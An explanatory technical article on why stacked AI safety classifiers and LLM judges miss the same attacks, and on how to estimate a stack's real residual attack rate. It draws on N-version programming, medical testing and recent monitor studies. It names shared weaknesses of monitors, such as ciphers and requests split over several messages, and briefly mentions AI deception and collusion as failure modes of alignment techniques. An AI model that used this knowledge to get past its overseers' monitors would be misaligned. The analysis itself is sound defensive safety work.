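In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, 300 succeeded with no classifier running and 40 succeeded behind layer A. Suppose 40 also succeed behind layer B alone, not necessarily the same ones. The joint miss rate should be calculated from the 300 attacks that the model would answer. Each layer lets through 40 of these, or 13.3%. If the layers miss independently within that group, about 5.3 attacks get through both, which is 0.53% of the original 1,000. Multiplying the overall rates, 4% by 4%, gives 0.16%, less than a third of that.

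In general, write a0 for the attack success rate with no layer running and a1, a2 and so on for the rates behind each layer alone. The corrected estimate is

product estimate = a0 × (a1/a0) × (a2/a0) × …

The ratio a1/a0 is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the first layer lets through. Without the correction, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1/a0 for every layer after the first. When a0 is 30%, multiplying the raw rates of four layers gives a figure about 37 times too low.

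The mistake can make useless layers appear to help. Alotaibi and Ahmed scored every layer on the same 800 attack prompts, of which 73.5% succeeded against Vicuna-7B with no safeguard. A filter for improbable text and a probe on one of the model's early layers each blocked none of them, so the success rate behind each was still 73.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives 54%, as if the pair had stopped about a quarter of the successful attacks. The corrected estimate is 73.5%, which is also what the pair would actually let through. For the six layers other than the guard model, the raw product is 11% and the corrected estimate is 53%.

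Refusals affect the correlation too. For these two layers, φ calculated from attack success is 1.00 only because both let every prompt through and the model then gives the same answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts so that readers can recognise this case. A tester who has those scores can also calculate φ using only the attacks that succeed without safeguards. If the layers only block, putting this φ and the ratios a1/a0 and a2/a0 into the two-layer formula and multiplying the result by a0 gives the exact residual attack rate.

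The correction doesn't work for a layer that changes the prompt, because such a layer can turn a refusal into an answer. One of the seven layers sends the model several copies of each prompt with some characters changed, and returns a reply that matches the majority on whether to refuse. On 100 prompts the researchers had optimized against this layer, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 42 with no safeguard and 53 with the layer running. The difference could be due to chance, but if the layer raises the attack success rate, a1/a0 is above 1 and can't be the share of attacks the layer lets through.

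### How many independent layers a stack is worth

Yang proposes a single number that summarizes how far a stack falls short of independence, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent, equally good layers that would have the same joint miss rate as the real stack. For equally good layers to stand in for unequal ones, each gets the geometric mean of the real miss rates, g. For two layers, g is the square root of m1·m2. If n such layers miss independently, their joint miss rate is g multiplied by itself n times. Solving for n gives

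n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ecologists use the same idea when they describe the diversity of a habitat by the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse.

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks and together miss 1% count as 2 independent layers. If they together miss 4.9%, they count as about 1.3, so the second adds less than a third of an independent layer. Yang's two language models with 59 misses each also count as about 1.3. A negatively correlated pair counts as more than 2. In the example where B misses half of all attacks but only 2 of the 100 that A misses, the two layers count as 4.1.

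If the layers overlap completely, the result is not always 1. The joint miss rate is then the smallest of the marginal rates, which gives a floor:

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

The floor is 1 only when all the miss rates are equal. Suppose the layers in one pair each miss 10% of attacks, while those in another miss 5% and 20%, so both pairs have a geometric mean of 10%. If each pair jointly misses 5%, both count as 1.3 layers. In the first pair, each layer catches half of what the other misses. In the second, 1.3 is the floor, and the weaker layer catches nothing the stronger one misses.

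For this reason Yang reports the floor with every count, and sometimes the count's position between the floor and the actual number of layers. On that scale the first pair scores 0.3 and the second scores 0. In an extreme case from the same study, a blocklist of 50 text patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. When it was paired with each of the language models, the floors were 1.83 to 1.88, so the counts of 1.91 to 1.97 layers look almost perfectly independent even though complete overlap would have scored nearly as high.

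The count is also a poor measure of how safe a stack is. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks count as 2 and let 25% through, while two layers that miss exactly the same 1% count as 1 and let only 1% through. If no attack in a test gets past every layer, the count is undefined because zero has no logarithm, so Yang gives only a lower limit.

Reliability engineers have an older measure of shared failure, the beta factor (β). In the simplest version, they assume that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a common cause that disables all the components at once, and that the rest happen independently. For two layers that each miss 10% and jointly miss 4.9%, β is about 0.46. As the overlap grows, β rises towards 1 and the number of multiplication-equivalent layers falls towards its minimum, but β doesn't measure how many independent layers the stack is worth.

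The simple beta-factor model is also less flexible than the chain rule. If a third layer with the same miss rate were added to this pair, the model would predict a joint miss rate of about 4.6%, because the common cause would disable the new layer too. A real third classifier might catch most of what the first two missed, or none of it. The model also can't describe layers whose misses are negatively correlated, because the fraction of failures due to the common cause can't be below zero.

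### The same formula in medical testing

Doctors often combine two imperfect tests for one disease, and medical statisticians have used the covariance formula for decades. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, trace the formula to Vacek (1985). A sick patient corresponds to an attack, and a test's miss rate is 1 minus its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects.

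If a positive result from either test is enough for a diagnosis, the tests form an any-block stack. If both must be positive, they work like an escalation stack. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an intestinal disease in sheep, gives formulas for both arrangements. In the notation used for classifiers, they are

share missed if either test is enough = m1·m2 + covariance

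share detected if both must be positive = (1−m1)(1−m2) + covariance

The covariance is the same in both, because swapping the ones and zeros in both columns doesn't change it.

Fanshawe and colleagues give an example in which patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of 10 patients with cancer. If the repeat test were equally good and independent, the two tests together would miss only 1% of cancers. But the repeat missed 2 of the 10, including the one the first had missed, so the pair missed 10%. The correlation was 0.67, the highest possible value when one test misses 10% and the other 20%. Ten patients are far too few to give a reliable rate, but it isn't surprising that a repeated test would miss some of the same cancers.

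Among the 1,299 patients without cancer, the first test wrongly flagged 129, or 9.9%. If errors were independent, at least one of two such tests would wrongly flag 18.9% of these patients. The actual figure was 13.6% because the tests often flagged the same people. An any-block stack likewise has fewer false positives when its classifiers wrongly flag the same inputs.

Independence is still a common assumption in this field. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* says this is because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another. Fanshawe and colleagues suggest trying several plausible values when nobody has measured the correlation. For two tests that each miss 10%, correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give joint miss rates of about 3%, 6% and 8%. A developer who knows only each classifier's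 miss rate could publish a similar range alongside the product of the two rates.

### What a correlated layer still removes

Positive correlation doesn't make a second layer pointless. Adding B to A lowers the stack's miss rate by

m1 × (1 − B's conditional miss rate)

If layers A and B each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, adding B to A lowers the miss rate from 10% to 1%. If the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.43, adding B lowers the miss rate to 4.9%, roughly half of A's rate alone.

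This formula is also more useful than the marginal miss rate for choosing a second layer. Of the 59 dangerous actions that Claude Opus missed in Yang's test, Claude Haiku caught 30 and the rule layer caught 52. The rule layer was the better addition, although it missed more of the dangerous actions overall (13.4%, compared with 10.5% for Haiku).

The reduction has to justify the layer's extra computing and the harmless requests it blocks. Claude Sonnet, when added to Haiku and Opus, caught only 3 of the 29 dangerous actions that both had missed, and it wrongly flagged 4 of 379 harmless actions. Stopping three more dangerous actions may well justify blocking up to four more harmless ones if each dangerous action could delete a company's database. In a product where nearly all traffic is harmless, a layer with the same error rates would block many harmless actions for every extra dangerous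 one it stopped.

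## Why different classifiers miss the same attacks

Two layers can miss the same attacks, even if separate teams built them from separate data, simply because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Nearly any classifier will flag a plain request for a bomb recipe, but many may pass the same request when it is split into ordinary-looking chemistry questions. The attacks that get past the first layer are therefore mostly hard ones, and the second layer is likely to do worse on them than on attacks in general.

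### Attacks that are hard for every layer

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 attacks are easy and 100 are hard, and that any layer misses 1% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Layer A misses 9 easy attacks and 60 hard ones, so its miss rate is 6.9%. Layer B has the same rate, and multiplying the two gives an estimated joint miss rate of 0.48%, or about 5 attacks in 1,000. But 60 of the 69 attacks that A misses are hard, and B misses 36 of those 60. The actual joint miss rate is 3.6%, more than seven times the estimate.

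Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the general rule in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Their model also fits a stack, with classifiers in place of programs and attacks in place of inputs.

In the model, each attack has a difficulty θ (theta), which is the share of all the classifiers a developer might have built that would miss it. Two layers count as independently built if the developer in effect draws them at random from that population. For one particular attack, the chance that the first layer misses it is θ, and the chance that both miss it is θ². The marginal miss rate m is the average of θ over all attacks, and the joint miss rate is the average of θ². The average of a square always equals the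 square of the average plus the variance, so

joint miss rate = m² + variance of difficulty

In the example, m² is 0.48% and the variance is 3.13%. The variance takes the place of the covariance in the two-layer formula. A variance can't be negative, so independently built layers miss, on average, at least as many attacks together as the product estimate predicts. Their average joint miss rate equals the product estimate only if every attack is equally hard.

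Layers can fail together even when they have no influence on each other. Eckhardt and Lee compare them to two coins that are tossed together under one of two conditions, chosen at random before each toss. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

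Each additional layer stops fewer attacks than the one before. In the example, a third layer of the same quality reduces the 36 attacks to about 22, and a fourth reduces them to about 13, because nearly all the remaining attacks are hard and each layer misses 60% of hard attacks. Multiplying the three layers' marginal miss rates predicts that only about one attack in 3,000 gets past all three.

A low miss rate doesn't make layers independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, 99% of inputs cause no software version to fail, and even the hardest inputs defeat only one version in ten. A typical version fails about once in 5,000 inputs. Two such versions would still fail together about 145 times as often as the product estimate predicts, even though the correlation between their failures (φ) would be only 0.03. When miss rates are very small, even a small correlation can make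 the product estimate wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The rule describes an average over all the pairs a developer might draw, so a particular pair can do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two given versions might fail on entirely different inputs. Developers also choose their layers deliberately, and if they have measured several candidates on the same attacks, they can pick a pair whose misses overlap less than average.

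### Layers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to versions that teams develop by different methods. An attack then has a separate difficulty for each kind of layer. A disguised request might be hard for a classifier that reads text but easy for a probe on the model's internal activity. The formula becomes

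joint miss rate = m1·m2 + covariance of the two difficulties

Two layers can jointly miss fewer attacks than the product of their miss rates predicts, because the covariance of their miss rates across attack types, unlike a variance, can be negative. For example, layer A might miss 20% of one type of attack and 2% of another, while layer B misses 2% of the first and 20% of the second. If the two types are equally common, each layer misses 11% overall, so the product estimate is 1.21%. But if the layers miss independently within each type, they jointly miss only 20% × 2% = 0.4% of attacks, about a third of the estimate. Under the same assumption, two layers with A's miss rates would jointly miss 2.02%.

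Two layers jointly miss fewer attacks than the product estimate only if the attacks that are harder than average for one layer tend to be easier than average for the other. The Gemini probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did better than the other on one type of attack, but both missed more of the attacks that a language model had rewritten than of the known jailbreaks. If the two types were equally common and misses were independent within each, the pair would jointly miss 4.5% at the miss rates that Google's researchers measured, compared with a product estimate of 3.3%.

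Mixing methods is still a reasonable default. In this model, a mixed pair never does worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs, because (θA − θB)² can't be negative. But it can do worse than the better unmixed pair, so adding a weak layer for variety may be a mistake when a second strong one is available.

### When the mix of attacks changes

Under both models, a stack's residual attack rate depends on which attacks people send. If the share of hard attacks rises, the rate rises even if no classifier changes. The table recalculates the first example, in which each layer misses 1% of easy attacks and 60% of hard ones, for different mixes of the two.

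| Share of attacks that are hard | Each layer alone misses | Product estimate | Both layers miss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.03% | 0.37% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.48% | 3.6% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 18.7% | 3.5% | 10.8% | 0.48 |
| 100% | 60% | 36% | 36% | 0 |

The correlation φ changes along with the miss rates, so a developer can't assume that a value measured on one list of attacks holds for another. In the last row, the layers miss independently, as the theory predicts when every attack is equally hard, but the stack has its highest overall miss rate.

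The same problem affects ordinary software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that a program's reliability is always specific to the environment it runs in, and that the usual prediction methods can't use test results from one environment to forecast reliability in another. A red-team list and a product's users, including its attackers, are different environments.

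Retraining both layers on the same missed attacks can improve each layer while hardly improving the stack. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If a developer retrained both classifiers until neither missed any easy attacks, each layer's miss rate in the 10% row would fall from 6.9% to 6.0%, but the joint miss rate would barely change from 3.6%, and φ would rise to 0.57.

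### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a single set would not remove the same faults from all of them.

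They then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. At least three failed together on 704 inputs, where fewer than one was expected, and eight failed together on two inputs.

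A marginal failure rate can be misleading. In one pair, the version from Irvine failed on only 0.09% of all inputs, but it failed on all 323 inputs where the version from Virginia failed.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

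Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a "casual programming process" with too little testing, and that a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later experiment with six versions, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

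Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through different mistakes. In their experiment, some programs had failed together because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code. They found no sign that the critics had tested independence. A NASA study had tested it, using 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, and the group also rejected independence. Its programmers had followed a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part in the study.

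The NASA result makes it hard to blame the finding on careless students, although another method might still reduce the overlap. Knight and Leveson had limited their claim from the start, since they had studied only one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They also found that using several versions helped. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a system of three, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times.

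Two classifiers can miss the same attacks even when they look very different inside and fail for different reasons. This may be the most important point for anyone building a stack.

N-version programming is popular again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, but language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with them. If one language model writes all the versions, though, they may share causes of failure beyond the difficulty of the problem.

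### Causes that AI classifiers share

Layers in a stack are often less independent than the students at two universities were. A developer may train several layers from the same written policy or on the same examples. If the policy doesn't mention a certain toxin, each layer can apply the policy perfectly and still let through questions about that toxin. Another layer trained on the same policy would not help.

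A shared gap like this sets a minimum for the joint miss rate. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks, including the same 2% that every layer misses, and that misses among the remaining 98% are independent. Two layers then let through 2.65% of attacks, three let through 2.05%, and ten let through 2.00%. Multiplying the ten layers' individual miss rates would give an estimate of one in ten billion.

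Layers may also share a base model, the general language model that a developer trains further to make a classifier. If the base model doesn't recognize a slang term or a chemical abbreviation, classifiers built on it may not recognize it either. The protected model can belong to the same family as the classifier. Anthropic, for example, has built classifiers on its small Claude Haiku models to guard larger Claude models. The protected model may then fail to recognize the same attacks that the classifier misses. If so, it would refuse a smaller share of the attacks that get past the classifier than of attacks in general.

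Classifiers with separate policies and separate base models can still have the same weaknesses. If they learned mostly from English prose, they may all do badly on a rare language, text in a cipher, or a request spread over many messages. A classifier at a different point in the stack can sometimes catch what the others miss. For example, if the prompt is in cipher but the model answers in plain English, the attack is easier to detect from the output than from the input. That advantage disappears if the attacker also gets the model to answer in cipher.

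Labelling errors can cause real shared misses or only apparent ones. If human labellers marked some dangerous requests as harmless, every classifier trained on those labels may learn to pass similar requests. Errors in the labels of a test set can instead make classifiers look more alike than they are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 supposed attacks are actually harmless, and that two good classifiers correctly pass all 20. If each also misses 49 of the 980 real attacks, independently of the other, the tester records 69 misses for each classifier and about 22 joint misses. The measured joint miss rate is 2.2%, but the rate on real attacks is only 0.25%. A tester who finds a high joint miss rate should reread the attacks that every layer missed before blaming the classifiers.

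### How often language models make the same mistakes

Comparing general-purpose language models on the same exam questions gives some idea of how much models from different companies have in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public sets of multiple-choice results, one from the Helm leaderboard with 71 models and one from Hugging Face with 349. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

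These results show that models tend to err in the same direction, but the percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong together, so they can't serve as a joint miss rate or as φ. When two classifiers that can only flag or pass a text both miss an attack, they always give the same wrong answer, because passing the text is the only way to miss it. Random guessing is also a low baseline for agreement, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

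Buying models from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than a buyer might hope. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Accuracy mattered much more, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. On Hugging Face, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, compared with 5 for the same difference in accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer almost every time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a developer who buys classifiers from two suppliers may not know what the suppliers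 have in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that is closer to φ. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would. The full version also accounts for which wrong answers each model gives and how confident it is in them. The similarity equals φ for plain yes-or-no verdicts from two classifiers with equal miss rates.

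Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions that strong models still get wrong explains little of this trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

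Difficulty may still explain much of the overlap between any two models, even if it doesn't explain why the overlap grows with accuracy. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an attack is "difficult" if most of the classifiers a developer might build would miss it, for whatever reason. That includes both attacks that are hard because every company trained on similar data and attacks that would puzzle a human expert. A developer can address only the first kind by adding a layer with different training.

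In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested were wrong on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, there would have been practically no such questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time. Some of the 160 may have a wrong answer in the official key, which would be another example of the labelling problem.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar overlap with more recent models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, although the weaker models in the vote probably also contributed.

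Voting failed even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, because nobody could tell which one without knowing the answer. An any-block stack doesn't have to choose, since it blocks an attack if any layer recognises it. But the errors still overlapped heavily. All the models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, whereas 15 independent models that were each wrong half the time would all be wrong on about 0.003%.

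All these studies used exam questions, and a classifier trained specifically to detect attacks might behave differently. The results apply more directly to a language model that judges whether a test attack succeeded. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found the same bias towards similar models even after controlling for accuracy. If a tester uses a judge that resembles the classifiers, it may miss some of the same dangerous answers they missed. The tester would then record those answers as harmless, and the measured residual attack rate would be too low.

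Dung and Mai looked for shared causes of failure by argument instead of measurement, and they studied alignment techniques rather than classifiers. They compared seven techniques for training or designing safe AI systems with seven conditions under which the techniques might fail. Training on feedback from another AI and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor share the same six failure modes, and training on human feedback has five of those six. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way. Other pairs overlap much less. Dangerous generalisation is the only clear failure mode shared by AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and their table and text are inconsistent about whether deception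 and collusion between AI systems are failure modes of iterated amplification, one of the seven techniques.

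## Measurements on fixed sets of attacks

A tester who runs several layers on the same prepared attacks can count the attacks that every layer misses and compare that count with the product estimate. In the few studies that allow this comparison, language models miss far more cases together than their separate miss rates predict, even when different companies made the models. Layers that work in different ways come closer to the product estimate but don't always match it.

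### Rules and language models on the same actions

The most detailed counts come from Yang's October 2026 preprint, which covers 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. According to their labels, a layer should block 560 of these actions, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. The stack consists of the rule layer of 174 text patterns and four language models, which Yang calls judges. Three judges are Anthropic's Claude models and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

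These layers check what an agent is about to do, whereas an input classifier checks what a user has typed. Both check text and either block it or let it through, but the numbers may not carry over to attacks on chatbots.

The table compares the product estimate with the measured joint miss rate for every pair of layers. A "review" verdict, which passes the action to a human, counts as a catch.

| Pair | Product estimate | Measured joint miss rate | φ |
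|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 1.4% | 1.6% (9) | 0.02 |
| Rules and Claude Sonnet | 2.3% | 1.8% (10) | −0.04 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.4% (2) | 0.04 |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% (29) | 0.43 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 1.8% | 7.7% (43) | 0.51 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.8% (49) | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 0.15% | 1.1% (6) | 0.25 |
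| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 0.15% | 1.1% (6) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 0.24% | 0.9% (5) | 0.15 |

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and Opus missed 10.5%. The share that both missed was about the product of those two rates, as expected if they fail independently. Haiku also missed 10.5%, but the share that both Haiku and Opus missed was nearly five times the product of their rates. The correlation between misses is statistically significant for all six pairs of judges and for none of the four pairs that include the rule layer.

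Yang tried to measure how much of the judges' overlap comes from actions that are hard to recognise. The method scores each action's difficulty by how many layers outside the pair under study missed it. Difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers are used for scoring and how "review" is counted. Yang concludes that the data can't settle the question. Disguised commands don't seem to cause the overlap, because actions that hide a command, for example by encoding it, got past two judges at once less often than other actions of similar difficulty.

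### How far the rule layer is from independence

Yang built the rule layer and is the preprint's only author. All three collections of actions come from the same project. The developers tuned the rules on one collection, and when a case in the second exposed a missing rule, they added the rule and kept the case in the collection. The rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those two collections. In the third, which covers cloud accounts, software deployment and other areas the rules were not written for, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%.

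A rule layer that misses half of all attacks can still be useful if it catches the ones the judges miss, but this one missed most of those too. Yang's statistics imply that, on those 87 actions, GPT-5.5 and Opus each missed 1, Sonnet missed 3 and Haiku missed 4. The rule layer caught two of Haiku's misses and none of the other judges'. If "review" counts as a miss, the judges missed more and the rule layer caught somewhat more of what they missed, but still less than half for three of the four judges.

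Combining the three collections also hides some overlap between the two layers' misses. In the largest collection, which has 344 dangerous actions, the rule layer missed 21 and Haiku missed roughly one in eight. If the misses were independent, two or three actions would get past both layers, but the published counts imply that seven did. This excess almost disappears from the combined figures because the rule layer does worst on the cloud actions, where Haiku does well. A developer whose agents handle only one kind of action would not benefit from that offset.

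Yang checked for this by comparing each action only with others from the same collection. The odds ratio used here is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules also missed, divided by the odds that it misses one they caught. A ratio of 1 means independence. The combined ratios for the four rule pairs ranged from 1.7 to 4.0. These all suggest that the judges and rules tend to miss the same actions, but there were too few joint misses to rule out chance.

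The rule layer looked even less independent on a test set from another team. Yang ran it and three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code from RedCode, a public collection, and every layer missed most of them. On the scale from complete overlap (0) to independence (1), pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, about halfway to independence, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rule layer and a judge still missed more of the same code than independence would predict, and most of that excess was on code that was also hard for the other layers.

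Failing to find a correlation doesn't prove there is none, so Yang also ran a test designed to establish independence. To pass, the 90% confidence interval for each rule pair's odds ratio had to lie between 0.5 and 2. Yang set this criterion before collecting the final verdicts but after analysing an older set. No pair passed. For the rules and Haiku, the interval was 0.56 to 2.32, which corresponds to a joint miss rate between about 0.9% and 2.6%. That range is consistent with the product estimate of 1.4%, but also with a rate nearly twice as high. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the interval was 0.31 to 10.

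All four rule pairs did pass a looser test, which only required φ to be between −0.30 and 0.30, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, a pair with an odds ratio of 8.5. The plan had already specified that a test such a pair could pass would prove nothing, so Yang discarded the test.

### Judges from different companies

Three of the four judges came from one company, so Yang added a fifth from DeepSeek and ran it on two of the collections. On the 431 dangerous actions in those collections, its misses correlated at 0.27 to 0.44 with those of the other judges and at 0.06 with those of the rule layer. The correlations among the Claude models are somewhat higher than those involving other companies' models if "review" counts as a catch, but most of the difference disappears if it counts as a miss. Yang reports no advantage from mixing vendors in the pairs whose model versions are on record.

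Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar result with more models and a task unrelated to attacks. Nine language models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong together on about 0.004% of items, but they were all wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%.

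The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Pairs from the same family averaged about 0.44, hardly more than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average to 0.46.

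The title refers to a formula for panels that vote. A panel of k models with an average correlation φ is worth about

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

For nine models and an average correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. An any-block stack doesn't take a vote, so the 51 items that all nine models missed would matter more to its developer. By Yang's measure, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.6 independent layers on those items, which happens to be close to the 2.2 votes.

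Kohli also tested whether hard items explain the overlap, measuring difficulty by disagreement among the 100 people. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation was only 0.06, so items that divide people account for little of the overlap. The models may share difficulties that people don't have, which this measure would miss. Some apparent errors may also be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, but the models' errors still overlapped heavily on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

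### "Review" verdicts and changing model versions

How a tester counts "review" verdicts can change the conclusions about a whole stack. The GPT-5.5 judge gave this verdict on 47 dangerous actions, far more than any other layer did. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so reports every result under both ways of counting.

| Result | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
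| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and each Claude model | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 catches that all three Claude models missed | 21 | 13 |
| Independent layers that GPT-5.5 and one Claude model are worth | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge did significantly better than two judges (largest collection) | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

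Yang says that the choice reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that deferred most often. "Reversed" slightly overstates some of the changes, such as the slightly lower numbers of independent layers. But the first row matters a lot to anyone choosing a layer, because GPT-5.5 is by far the most accurate judge if someone is on duty to handle the cases it defers, and otherwise only about as accurate as Haiku and Opus.

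The second problem was that Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests Yang addressed to Opus 5. This happened in 50 of the 112 batches of verdicts, and in 36 of those 50 the only sign was a field in the reply that names the model. The substitutions affected 79% of the dangerous cloud actions but only 32% of the dangerous actions in the collection used to tune the rules, so a comparison between the two collections would partly have compared two models. Yang had planned to discard verdicts from the less common model, but this would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so the main results include verdicts from both.

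A layer's miss rate can vary greatly between model versions. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 5 had missed 95. The same version also behaved differently under different test conditions. In an older run with other instructions and larger batches, the model recorded as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones, compared with 76 wrongly flagged in the new run.

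The correlations changed much less. With the fixed versions, and "review" counted as a miss, φ was between 0.34 and 0.58 for pairs of judges and between −0.05 and 0.04 for pairs that included the rule layer. Yang recommends that people testing a stack state how they count "review" and record the model named in every reply. Both take little effort. A developer who multiplies miss rates from two publications usually can't tell whether either rate still applies to the model now running.

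### A probe and a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity, with classifiers that read the text. They scored their set of about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and another built on a model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5. None of the exchanges came from people whose attempts had been used to train the classifiers.

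Overlap was measured with a rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers order the attacks from least to most suspicious. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two text classifiers. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the lower correlation probably comes from what the probe reads or how it works.

Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the probe making more independent errors, but a rank correlation over all the attacks doesn't measure whether the classifiers miss the same ones. Two classifiers could rank the attacks they both catch easily in different orders and still miss the same few. The paper doesn't give a joint miss rate to compare with the product of the separate miss rates.

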